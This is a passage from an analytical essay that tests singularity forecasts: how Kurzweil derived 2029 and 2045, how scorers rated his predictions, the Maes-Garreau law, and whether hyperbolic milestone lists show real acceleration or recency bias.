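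Kurzweil's broadest claim, made in Edge's *The Singularity*, is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. The figure comes from counting each of the ten decades at the rate reached at its end, which gives 20 years of progress, then 40, then 80, up to 10,240, for a total of about 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can check whether the rate of progress has doubled, because Kurzweil has no unit for progress, just as Adams had none for thought.

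A doubly exponential curve rises extremely fast but, like the first of Sandberg's two equations, stays finite at every date. Kurzweil therefore had to get his dates from when computing would reach chosen thresholds. For human-level AI, the threshold was the computing power of the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that imitating the function of every brain region would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and simulating every neuron and connection in detail about 10¹⁹. If computing power doubles every year, it reaches the second figure ten years after the first. Kurzweil allowed time for the software and predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation that judges cannot distinguish from a person's.

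Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by comparing the computing capacity built in a single year with that of all human brains. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by 2045, so a trillion dollars, roughly what the world then spent on computing each year, would buy 10³⁵. He put the capacity of ten billion human brains at 10²⁶. The machines built that year would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, a change he considered profound enough to call the singularity. The threshold of a billion was his choice and does not follow from the curve. If he had chosen a million, the date would have been as much as ten years earlier.

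Both dates rest on the assumption that intelligence follows once there is enough hardware. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish predictions about "grind", where the advance takes only a known amount of work, from predictions about advances that need new insights. People forecast grind fairly well, and Moore's law may be the best example of grind. A forecaster who argues from Moore's law to AI must also show that no new insights are necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many skip this step.

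### The computing curve after 2008

Kurzweil's 2010 essay brought the curve up to 2008, and his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* extended it to 2023. The best test of the curve after 2008 is a prediction from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He wrote that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019 dollars, would do 20 million billion calculations a second. *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that did 11 trillion and found the iMac about 1,000 times too slow.

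That comparison is too harsh, because graphics cards provided cheaper calculations than desktop computers. In 2019, $6,000 would have bought six of Nvidia's best gaming graphics cards at list price, together performing about 80 trillion calculations a second. Kurzweil's figure was about 250 times higher. By 2025 the same money, adjusted for inflation, bought almost four of the newest cards, which performed about 400 trillion calculations a second, so his figure was still about 50 times higher.

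Computing per dollar has also doubled more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. His 1999 prediction required it to double in a little under a year, and his doubly exponential curve required that time to shrink. Nvidia's top gaming card did about 13 trillion calculations a second for $999 in 2018 and about 105 trillion for $1,999 in 2025. That is a fourfold improvement per dollar in a little over six years, or one doubling about every three years.

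Kurzweil did not say how precise a calculation must be, so his prediction can be judged either fifty-fold wrong or nearly right. The figures above count operations on numbers with about seven significant digits, but neural networks can work with much less precise ones. Nvidia's count of the simplest operations on the 2025 card is about thirty times higher. By that count, the prediction for 2019 was within a factor of two of being right in 2025, six years late.

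The cost of AI has fallen much faster than the cost of hardware, because researchers have also improved the programs. Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate covers only a few years, but it supports Kurzweil's general view of information technology better than his own chart does.

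The shift to new computing technologies has been less dramatic than Kurzweil expected. He predicted that carbon nanotube chips would be common in 2019, but silicon has no rival yet. Manufacturers do stack memory chips in three dimensions, as he foresaw. Much of the gain in computing power came from highly parallel silicon chips, which run neural networks well. He correctly predicted in 1999 that massively parallel neural networks would be widely used.

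### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019. Few forecasters have left such a long dated list. Several people have scored it, with very different results:

| Scorer | Target year | Number of statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | at most 6% |
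| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports the first count, in which Kurzweil rated 89 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In October 2010 he counted 147 predictions in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He complained that critics picked out a few misses and ignored the rest. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, omitting almost all of the 127 Kurzweil considered accurate. The complaint was fair, since a scorer who chooses which predictions to discuss can skew the result.

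Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided that problem by splitting the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruiting volunteers to judge them. As he describes in *Assessing Kurzweil*, each of the nine volunteers worked through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose the easy or the embarrassing ones. They made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. He also told the volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous statements and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

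A second group used Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points, and could choose which statements to judge. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%. He thought Kurzweil was a very poor judge of his own record but still an acceptable forecaster, because the predictions were specific and even 30% accuracy is much better than chance.

Part of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry." He counted this as true because people carried smartphones in shirt pockets and wore small iPods on their sleeves. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and counted music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and counted this as true because makers of image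 sensors stacked their chips. Each reading is possible, but few people in 1999 would have understood the predictions that way.

Late scoring accounts for another part. Kurzweil rated predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a few years because, he said, he had made predictions for decades, not single years. Many of his predictions stay true once they come true, so a scorer who waits long enough will pass most of them. Yet Kurzweil wrote in the same essay that most inventors fail because their timing is wrong, and that he studied trends to get it right. If a technology doubles in power every year, an invention that arrives five years late needed 32 times as much power as the forecaster expected.

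A forecaster can also get credit by accident if predictions are judged after their date. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019 but largely true for part of 2020 because of the pandemic. Armstrong was collecting assessments of the 2019 predictions then, and asked the volunteers to judge them by conditions in 2019.

The score also depends on how the predictions are divided into separate statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A scorer can count this as one wrong prediction or as one wrong and one right. Readers of the assessment also pointed out that many of the predictions restate the same trend, so one correct judgment about the speed of chips can be counted as a success many times. The 127 successes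 Kurzweil claimed are therefore far from 127 independent tests of his method.

Some of the volunteers' errors would lower Kurzweil's score. Volunteers may not have known about technologies that already existed in 2011, and a volunteer who misunderstands a specific prediction will usually mark it false. These biases could explain some of the gap between 42% and 86%, but probably not most of it. In several of the cases Kurzweil defended, he and his critics agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the words of the prediction meant.

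Scores fell sharply for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. They rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. The worst failures concerned virtual reality, including his prediction that three-dimensional images would make a phone caller seem to be in the room. One of his best predictions was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. One commenter on the assessment thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software, including speech recognition and translation.

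There is little to compare these percentages with. Dan Luu, who scored several well-known futurists in *futurist predictions*, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. Luu and Armstrong used different standards, so their numbers are not directly comparable. They do suggest that 42% for ten-year predictions is a good result for a futurist, although it is half of what Kurzweil claimed.

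### Whether forecasters date it within their own lifetimes

Critics often dismiss dates like 2045 as wishful thinking by people who hope that superintelligent machines will save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about colleagues who expected to copy their minds into computers. She compared the date each had predicted with the year that person would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case. She did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed a law based on the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favorable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half fell before the forecaster's death,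 assuming everyone lives to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives. Of the 95 dated predictions in their database, they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55. Only 12 of those 55 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window, so the clustering is slight at most.

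A second check of the same database supports the same conclusion. If people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters should expect it much sooner than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero. It adds that the law may still hold for mind uploading, because that would save people from death more directly than human-level AI would.

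Here is how old the four forecasters would have been on their own dates:

| Forecaster | Year of prediction | Predicted date | Years ahead | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | by 2000 | 35 | 84 |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | about 2036 | 51 | 110 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | 61 to 86 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | 30 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | 40 | 97 |

Every date except Solomonoff's fits Kelly's loose version of the law, which assumes a lifespan of 100 years. But any date within the next forty years would also fit if the person giving it were under 60. Kurzweil probably hopes to live to see his dates, since he and the doctor Terry Grossman have written two books on prolonging life. That is a reason to check how he chose his thresholds, but it doesn't affect whether the dates are right.

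Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different pattern, in which forecasters put AI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. Such a date is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove it wrong for most of a career. About a third of the predictions fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers. This result received a lot of attention, but Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) showed that it came from misreading a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and several people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both categories.

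With the groups re-sorted, 54% of predictions from general-AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else. The preference for that range is real but much stronger among general-AI researchers and futurists than in the other two groups. These two groups may know more, or they may have taken up the subject because they already expected AI soon. The tests of the Maes-Garreau law did not use the faulty column, so the correction does not affect them.

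### Where the open dates stand in December 2026

Vinge's prediction requires a machine, a network or an enhanced person with greater than human intelligence by the end of 2030. Kurzweil's first prediction requires a computer that passes the Turing test by the end of 2029. Whether a computer passes depends heavily on how strict the test is. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a harder version, in which each judge questions the machine for two hours.

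AI systems already exceed nearly everyone at some kinds of thinking, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 mathematicians and AI together settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Armstrong and Sotala had used it in 2012 as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and they guessed from its age that a solution was probably not close. AI also does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so the feedback Good described has begun to operate, though people still direct the research. Good's definition requires a system that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and no system does so yet.

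Two co-founders of Google DeepMind expect the broader threshold soon. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance to what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). If either is right, Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 were very good predictions.

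An outside panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked the panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. These dates are later partly because beating strong professionals in every such occupation is harder than matching a typical person's range of abilities. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn. Hassabis and Legg know more about unreleased systems than most of the panel, but they also lead the work they are forecasting.

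If the panel is right, Solomonoff's date of 2036 is too early, and Vinge's latest date is too early by about twenty years. Kurzweil could still win his bet, because a machine may pass for human in conversation long before it can do every professional's job. His prediction for 2045 would fail. It requires machines with a billion times the capacity of all human brains to have transformed human life by then, but on the panel's median dates, machines would not yet be able to replace a good accountant, lawyer and engineer.

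## Lists of milestones that seem to converge on the present

Kurzweil dated the singularity from trends in computing, but he also argued that all of history, from the first stars to the Internet, follows one accelerating pattern. His evidence was a list of milestones, events he considered major turning points in the history of life, society or technology. Other writers have made similar lists, and on most of them the gaps between milestones shrink toward zero at a date within a few decades of when the author made the list. This may be because great changes really are coming faster and faster, or because of recency bias, the tendency to remember, record and count more events the closer they are to the present.

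### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Near* plots each milestone's age on the horizontal axis and the time to the next milestone on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. It places the origin of life 4 billion years ago and cells with a nucleus 2 billion years later, and the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 125 years later. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

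On this line, the wait for the next milestone is always about half of the milestone's age. Milestones that came at a steady rate, say one every million years, would lie on a level line, so the chart can distinguish acceleration from steady change. But it cannot show when the acceleration ends. The horizontal axis measures time back from the present, so if the wait is always half of the age, the wait reaches zero at an age of zero, which is today. An essay in Veneer Magazine makes this objection to every graph with two logarithmic axes. The objection is correct for Kurzweil's line but not for every such graph, because a level line never reaches zero.

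The American blogger Kevin Drum extended the line in September 2005. According to Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), he calculated that a major innovation was due in March 2006. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic. He was right about his chart, which therefore gives no support to 2045 or any other date.

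### Korotayev's hyperbola

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev later worked out which curve the milestones follow. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, replaced the time to the next milestone with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. If the next milestone comes 50 years later, the rate is 1/50, or 0.02 a year. He took this step from Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist who had made his own list. He then used 27 milestones that Kurzweil had borrowed from the forecaster Theodore Modis, running from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, and looked for the singularity date that gave the best fit. The result was

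rate = 2.054/(2029 − t).

This is the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted to population, with the rate of milestones in place of the number of people. When Korotayev let the exponent vary, it came out at 1.003. The fit accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.999). The formula gives a rate of about one milestone per billion years 2 billion years ago, one per thousand years around the time of Christ and one per century around 1800.

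Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola on the same data and got an R² of only 0.28 for the exponential. The disagreement is partly about what to put on the horizontal axis. Each gap on the list is about half as long as the one before, so Kurzweil's description fits the change from one milestone to the next. But plotted against calendar dates, gaps that keep halving give Korotayev's hyperbola, which has a definite end date.

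Korotayev repeated the calculation with Panov's list of 20 milestones, which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and got 1.886/(2027 − t), again with an R² of 0.999. Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, had worked separately and had no source in common. Only one milestone, the origin of life 4 billion years ago, has about the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev wrote that he had doubted such lists and still had many complaints about the choice and dating of the events, but the nearly identical equations convinced him that the acceleration was real.

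Korotayev read the singularity date, 2029, as a sign of an inflection point, after which change slows down, rather than an explosion, because population had followed a hyperbola with nearly the same date and then fallen away from it. He thought the slowdown had begun decades earlier. As evidence he cited figures on population, economic growth and technological progress, and the work of Modis and the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, who had both concluded that the acceleration was ending. However, neither of the lists he fitted departs clearly from the hyperbola. The last gap in Panov's list, from 1950 to 1991, is 41 years, exactly what the hyperbola gives.

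The predicted date of the singularity also depends on the method. Panov used his own list and a formula in which each phase of history is 2.67 times shorter than the last, and got 2004. Korotayev used a different method on the same events and got 2027. In 2001, Grinchenko used a third method and a different series of events, and got 1981.

### Where the milestones came from

Kurzweil presented his chart as a combination of 15 independent sources. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that all the data came from two of his own articles and were much weaker than Kurzweil suggested. Modis had collected 14 sets of milestones, but two were not independent because the other 12 had strongly influenced them. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, had supplied one of these two without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. The other consisted of Modis's own guesses. One of the 12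 came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil reached 15 by adding the set from Modis's second article, which was the average of 13 of the others.

Most of the sets covered only part of the timeline. The astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" was the only dated set that ran from the Big Bang to the present. Modis pointed out that each specialist concentrated on one discipline, which gave the milestones uneven weight. This can produce a hyperbola even if history did not accelerate. Suppose a cosmologist lists ten events over billions of years, a palaeontologist ten over hundreds of millions, an archaeologist ten over tens of thousands and a historian ten over the last few thousand. The events in the combined list will get closer together toward the present because the specialists in more recent events study shorter periods.

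Before Kurzweil's book came out, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked in *Postscript Re* whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots on arbitrarily chosen milestones. The choice of milestones favours our own ancestry. After the dinosaurs die out, Modis's 27 milestones follow one branch of life through the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutans and the split between humans and chimpanzees. A list tracing the ancestry of cows would share the early entries but have other branchings in place of these, and might well show no burst of change in the last few million years.

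Modis (2025) revised his list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, combining Sagan's calendar, Boyer's 25 milestones, 25 from himself and a colleague, and 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions to a list he showed them. The revised list has 128 milestones. ChatGPT's training data very probably included earlier lists of this kind, among them those of Kurzweil and Modis, so its 25 milestones are hardly a separate source.

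To reduce the 128 events to 14 milestones, Modis sorted them into time bins that grow geometrically wider toward the past, and dated each milestone by the average date of a cluster. Such bins make sense for a timeline of 700,000 years, but they separate recent events much more finely than old ones. On the final list, farming and the first cities are one milestone, though several thousand years separate them, while the Internet and artificial intelligence are two milestones 28 years apart.

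The predicted date of the singularity depends on how milestones are grouped. A historian in the distant future might treat everything from the steam engine to AI as a single industrial transformation, as Modis treats farming and cities. Averaging the dates of those five milestones puts the transformation at about 1934. The gap after the Renaissance then grows from 287 years to 421, and under Korotayev's rule the singularity implied by that gap moves from 2087 to 2355.

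### How memory alone produces a hyperbola

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found that each main chapter of human history falls half as far from 2040 as the one before it. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes of 80 years before that date, the bow and arrow came 256 lifetimes before it, farming 128 and writing 64, and so on down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He warned that he might be noticing patterns that fitted his wishes, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see the end of the series.

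Schmidhuber also suggested that the pattern may come from the way people store the past. Individuals, and the history books of whole societies, may give equal space to periods that grow longer the further back they lie. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. A list of milestones based on such a memory would show history speeding up, whenever it was drawn up. He imagined a historian of 1525 who listed European printing in about 1444, the voyage to America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would end in 1540.

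The mathematics is short. Suppose an author makes a list at date t₀, and each milestone on it is r times as old as the next. A milestone of age A is then followed by one of age A/r, so

gap = A − A/r = A(r − 1)/r.

The rate of milestones is one divided by the gap, and the age A is t₀ − t, which gives

rate = [r/(r − 1)]/(t₀ − t).

If each milestone on a list is twice as old as the next, the rate of milestones follows an exact hyperbola whose singularity is the date on which the author made the list. The hyperbola's numerator is 2/(2 − 1), or 2. Korotayev's numerators, 2.054 and 1.886, correspond to ratios of 1.95 and 2.13. A list with about one milestone for each doubling of the distance into the past therefore produces his equation, including the constant, without any acceleration in history. The constant also depends on how the gaps are dated. Korotayev notes that it comes out closer to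 1 if each gap is dated from its middle instead of its start.

An even spread over logarithmic time also shows up in a simple count of the milestones in each tenfold step back from 2000:

| Years before 2000 | Modis's 27 milestones | Panov's 20 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion or more | 4 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
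| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| less than 10 | 1 | 1 |

If milestones had come at a steady rate, more than half would fall in the first row. Instead, each row down to the last century has two to four. Both Schmidhuber's rule of equal space and a real hyperbola would produce this pattern, so the count alone is not enough to decide between them.

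The last two rows explain why the fits gave 2027 and 2029 when Modis and Panov made their lists between 2002 and 2005. Both lists have fewer recent milestones than the pattern requires, perhaps because Modis and Panov hesitated to judge events so soon. The longer gaps at the end push the best-fitting date later. If the memory explanation is right, a similar list made in 2100 would put the singularity some decades after 2100.

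### A worked example with 14 milestones

Modis's newest list is short enough to check by hand. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, gives 14 milestones and counts their ages from the year 2000. He uses them to argue that the complexity of society is near its peak, but they can equally test Korotayev's rule. With the constant rounded to 2, the rate after a milestone at date t is 2/(t* − t), so the gap D to the next milestone is half of the time left. Rearranging gives t* = t + 2D, and each pair of neighbouring milestones then implies its own singularity date:

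| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Implied singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 698,000 BCE | 400,000 | about 102,000 CE |
| *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 298,000 BCE | 200,000 | about 102,000 CE |
| Earliest burials | 98,000 BCE | 60,000 | about 22,000 CE |
| Earliest rock art | 38,000 BCE | 29,930 | about 21,900 CE |
| Farming, first cities | 8070 BCE | 4,620 | 1170 |
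| Wheel, writing | 3450 BCE | 2,914 | 2378 |
| Buddha, democracy | 536 BCE | 1,121 | 1706 |
| Zero and decimals | 585 | 928 | 2441 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1513 | 287 | 2087 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 2006 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 1995 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 2041 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 2051 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2023 | not yet known | none |

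The nine pairs since farming give dates from 1170 to 2441. Only the five pairs since the Renaissance give dates near the present, and those dates span 92 years. The older pairs barely constrain the date because a small error in a long gap moves it by centuries. If the gap after the invention of farming had been 9% longer, the implied singularity would be in 2029 instead of 1170.

Yet the whole list gives an excellent fit on logarithmic axes. With the singularity set at 2029, a straight line has an R² of 0.995, and its equation is 2.0/(2029 − t) with an exponent of 1.01, almost exactly Korotayev's. Setting the date at 2060 gives an R² of 0.997, 2100 gives 0.996, and even 2200 gives 0.989. The high R² is therefore weak evidence for any particular date, because dates a lifetime apart fit almost equally well. The exponent changes to compensate for the change in date, as it did in the population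 fits, and reaches 1.10 for 2100.

R² is so high because it measures the misses against the total variation in the data, and here the gaps run from 28 years to 400,000, a factor of about 14,000. With a date of 2029, the line typically misses a gap by about a quarter, which is small compared with that range. On Modis's older list, the gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* is 1.65 million years. Korotayev's formula gives 1.07 million, a miss of more than half a million years, yet the fit has an R² of 0.999. As Technology Liberation Front observed about Kurzweil's chart, doubling or halving a value barely shifts its point. On an axis that runs from 10 billion years to 5 years, a doubling covers about 3% of the length.

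The two quantities in the plot are also linked by definition, because the next milestone has to fall between the current one and the singularity, so the gap is always a fraction of the time left. If a computer picked each gap at random, as any share from a tenth to nine tenths of the time remaining until 2029, the plot would still have an R² of about 0.97 for 14 milestones and about 0.99 for 27. Korotayev's 0.999 is higher because his gaps are a more consistent share of the time left, but most of the apparent precision comes from the way the plot is constructed.

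Modis made a related complaint about Kurzweil's use of R² values as a sign that his exponential fits were good. He drew a graph in which the data points and the line meant to describe them follow quite different trends, one rising steeply and the other almost level, yet R² is 1.000. He recommended adding up the squared distances between the points and the curve instead. For milestones, the result would depend on how distance is measured, because the oldest gaps would dominate a sum in years, while errors of hundreds of thousands of years would hardly count in percentages.

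Changes to the list show how little the fit depends on the events. In 2003 Modis dated *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000. In 2026 he dated fire to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000, which reversed their order but left the hyperbola almost unchanged.

The best-fitting date did change, from 2029 for Modis's older list to the late 2050s for the newer one, or to about 2040 if the exponent stays fixed at 1. Part of the reason is the long gap between the Internet milestone in 1995 and the AI milestone in 2023. Korotayev's formula, started from 1995, puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis has recorded only the one in 2023. Filling the gaps with smartphones, the Covid vaccines or the first AI proofs of famous conjectures would not test the formula, because those events would have been chosen to match it.

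### Reasons to think the spacing is real

Korotayev's main reply is that Modis and Panov made separate lists and got the same curve. This would be good evidence if their errors were independent, but recency bias would affect both lists in the same way. Both were physicists working in the early 2000s, and although they read different books, they had a similar general education in the history of life and civilisation. Schmidhuber raised this point about Kurzweil's historians, who were all contemporaries. Korotayev's case is also weakened by the differences between the lists, because two careful authors should find mostly the same great turning points if history had a fixed set of them. Modis and Panov got the same curve from mostly different turning points, which suggests that the curve comes from how people make lists.

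Population figures offer a different kind of support, since nobody chooses them for being memorable. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. The factors match because the population and milestone hyperbolas have nearly the same singularity. On a hyperbola, population rises by the same factor by which the time left before the singularity falls, and that time falls by a constant factor from one milestone to the next. Fomin's result therefore adds nothing to the agreement between the two singularity dates, and Korotayev cautioned that this agreement owes a great deal to coincidence.

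Modis once raised the recency objection himself, writing that there might be no acceleration at all and that events might only seem less important the longer ago they happened. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list, he wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. He now argues that the few most important milestones should keep their importance over time. He adds that his curve depends mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onward, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten a great event from the last five centuries.

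He is probably right about forgetting. But people may also overrate recent events, or split up developments that later generations will see as one. Modis says that people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once. That is true, but they would have said the same of many inventions that now share a single entry, such as the telephone, the radio and the aeroplane. Relying on the last five centuries also leaves only six milestones and five gaps, which weakens the claim to a pattern over 700,000 years.

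A mechanism would help the case for real acceleration, and Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) propose one in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. New things often combine old ones, as the printing press combined movable type, ink and a screw press. With M elements there are about 2ᴹ possible combinations, so each new element doubles the number. If each extra element in a combination multiplies its chance of success by a factor α below 1, the rate of new milestones grows in proportion to (1 + α)ᴹ. Each milestone then raises the rate by the same percentage, which gives a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, as in Korotayev's fit. They estimated α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, so each milestone would raise the rate by 67% or 84%.

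This is a reasonable account of technology, but it fits the lists less well. It is hard to see how the extinction of the dinosaurs could combine with flowering plants to produce the first hominids. Bellina and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones and assumed that any combination might matter. Their model never becomes infinite when milestones arrive one at a time, as they do in reality, and they consider a reliable singularity date almost impossible to estimate. Their appendix also repeats Modis's ages unchanged but describes them as years before 2020 instead of 2000, which would put the Internet milestone in 2015.

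### Tests that could decide

The two explanations predict different results for lists compiled in earlier periods. If change follows a hyperbola toward the 2020s or 2030s, a list compiled in 1500, 1700 or 1900 should point to roughly the same date, with a wide margin of error. If the pattern comes from memory, each list should converge on the time it was compiled. Cutting off a modern list at 1500 would not test this, because its author has already left out events that people in 1500 thought important. A researcher would have to collect old chronicles and universal histories, decide in advance how to date their turning points, and fit the same equation to each.

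Such a test can be tried on an early list, from a sketch of human progress published in 1795, in which the French philosopher Condorcet divided history into ten epochs. Three of the later ones begin with the revival of learning around the time of the Crusades, the invention of printing, and Descartes. If these fall in about 1100, 1450 and 1637, then in 1794 they were 694, 344 and 157 years old, each roughly twice as old as the next. Under Korotayev's rule, the gap after the Crusades implies a singularity in 1800 and the gap after printing implies one in 1824. The epoch of Descartes ended with the founding of the French Republic in 1792, and that gap implies 1947. The first two dates fall close to Condorcet's own time, as the memory explanation requires, but the third does not, and one list of loosely dated epochs is far too little to settle the matter. Adams is another partial case, since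 the main version of his calculation, made in 1909, ended in 1921.

Another approach is to use records kept as events happened, so that memory doesn't affect the selection. Bellina and colleagues examined one such record, United States patents, and found that their number grew exponentially after about 1860, rather than hyperbolically toward a singularity. Patents are an imperfect measure of great changes, since most are minor and their number depends on the law and on what companies choose to protect.

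## Forecasts of levelling off and how they fared

Some forecasters expected the acceleration of history to end in a slowdown instead of an explosion. Most of them used the logistic curve, and several gave a ceiling or a date for the slowdown. Most put the ceiling too low or the slowdown too early.

### Finding a ceiling from early data

Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, Ceʳ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵐ⁾, the path that growth would follow if there were no ceiling C. Dividing one formula by the other gives

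logistic = exponential × (1 − N/C).

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10% and 50% at the midpoint. A quantity of 1 million is 1% below its exponential if the ceiling is 100 million, and 0.1% below if the ceiling is a billion. To tell these two ceilings apart, a forecaster would need data accurate to better than 1%.

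In practice the problem is worse, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data. An S-curve that starts out growing at 3% a year takes 80 years to climb from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and throughout that time an exponential growing at 2.9% a year stays within about 1.5% of it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) found that an exponential described cumulative US oil production as well as an S-curve did until 1951. By his estimate, the country had by then extracted about 20% of all the oil it would ever produce.

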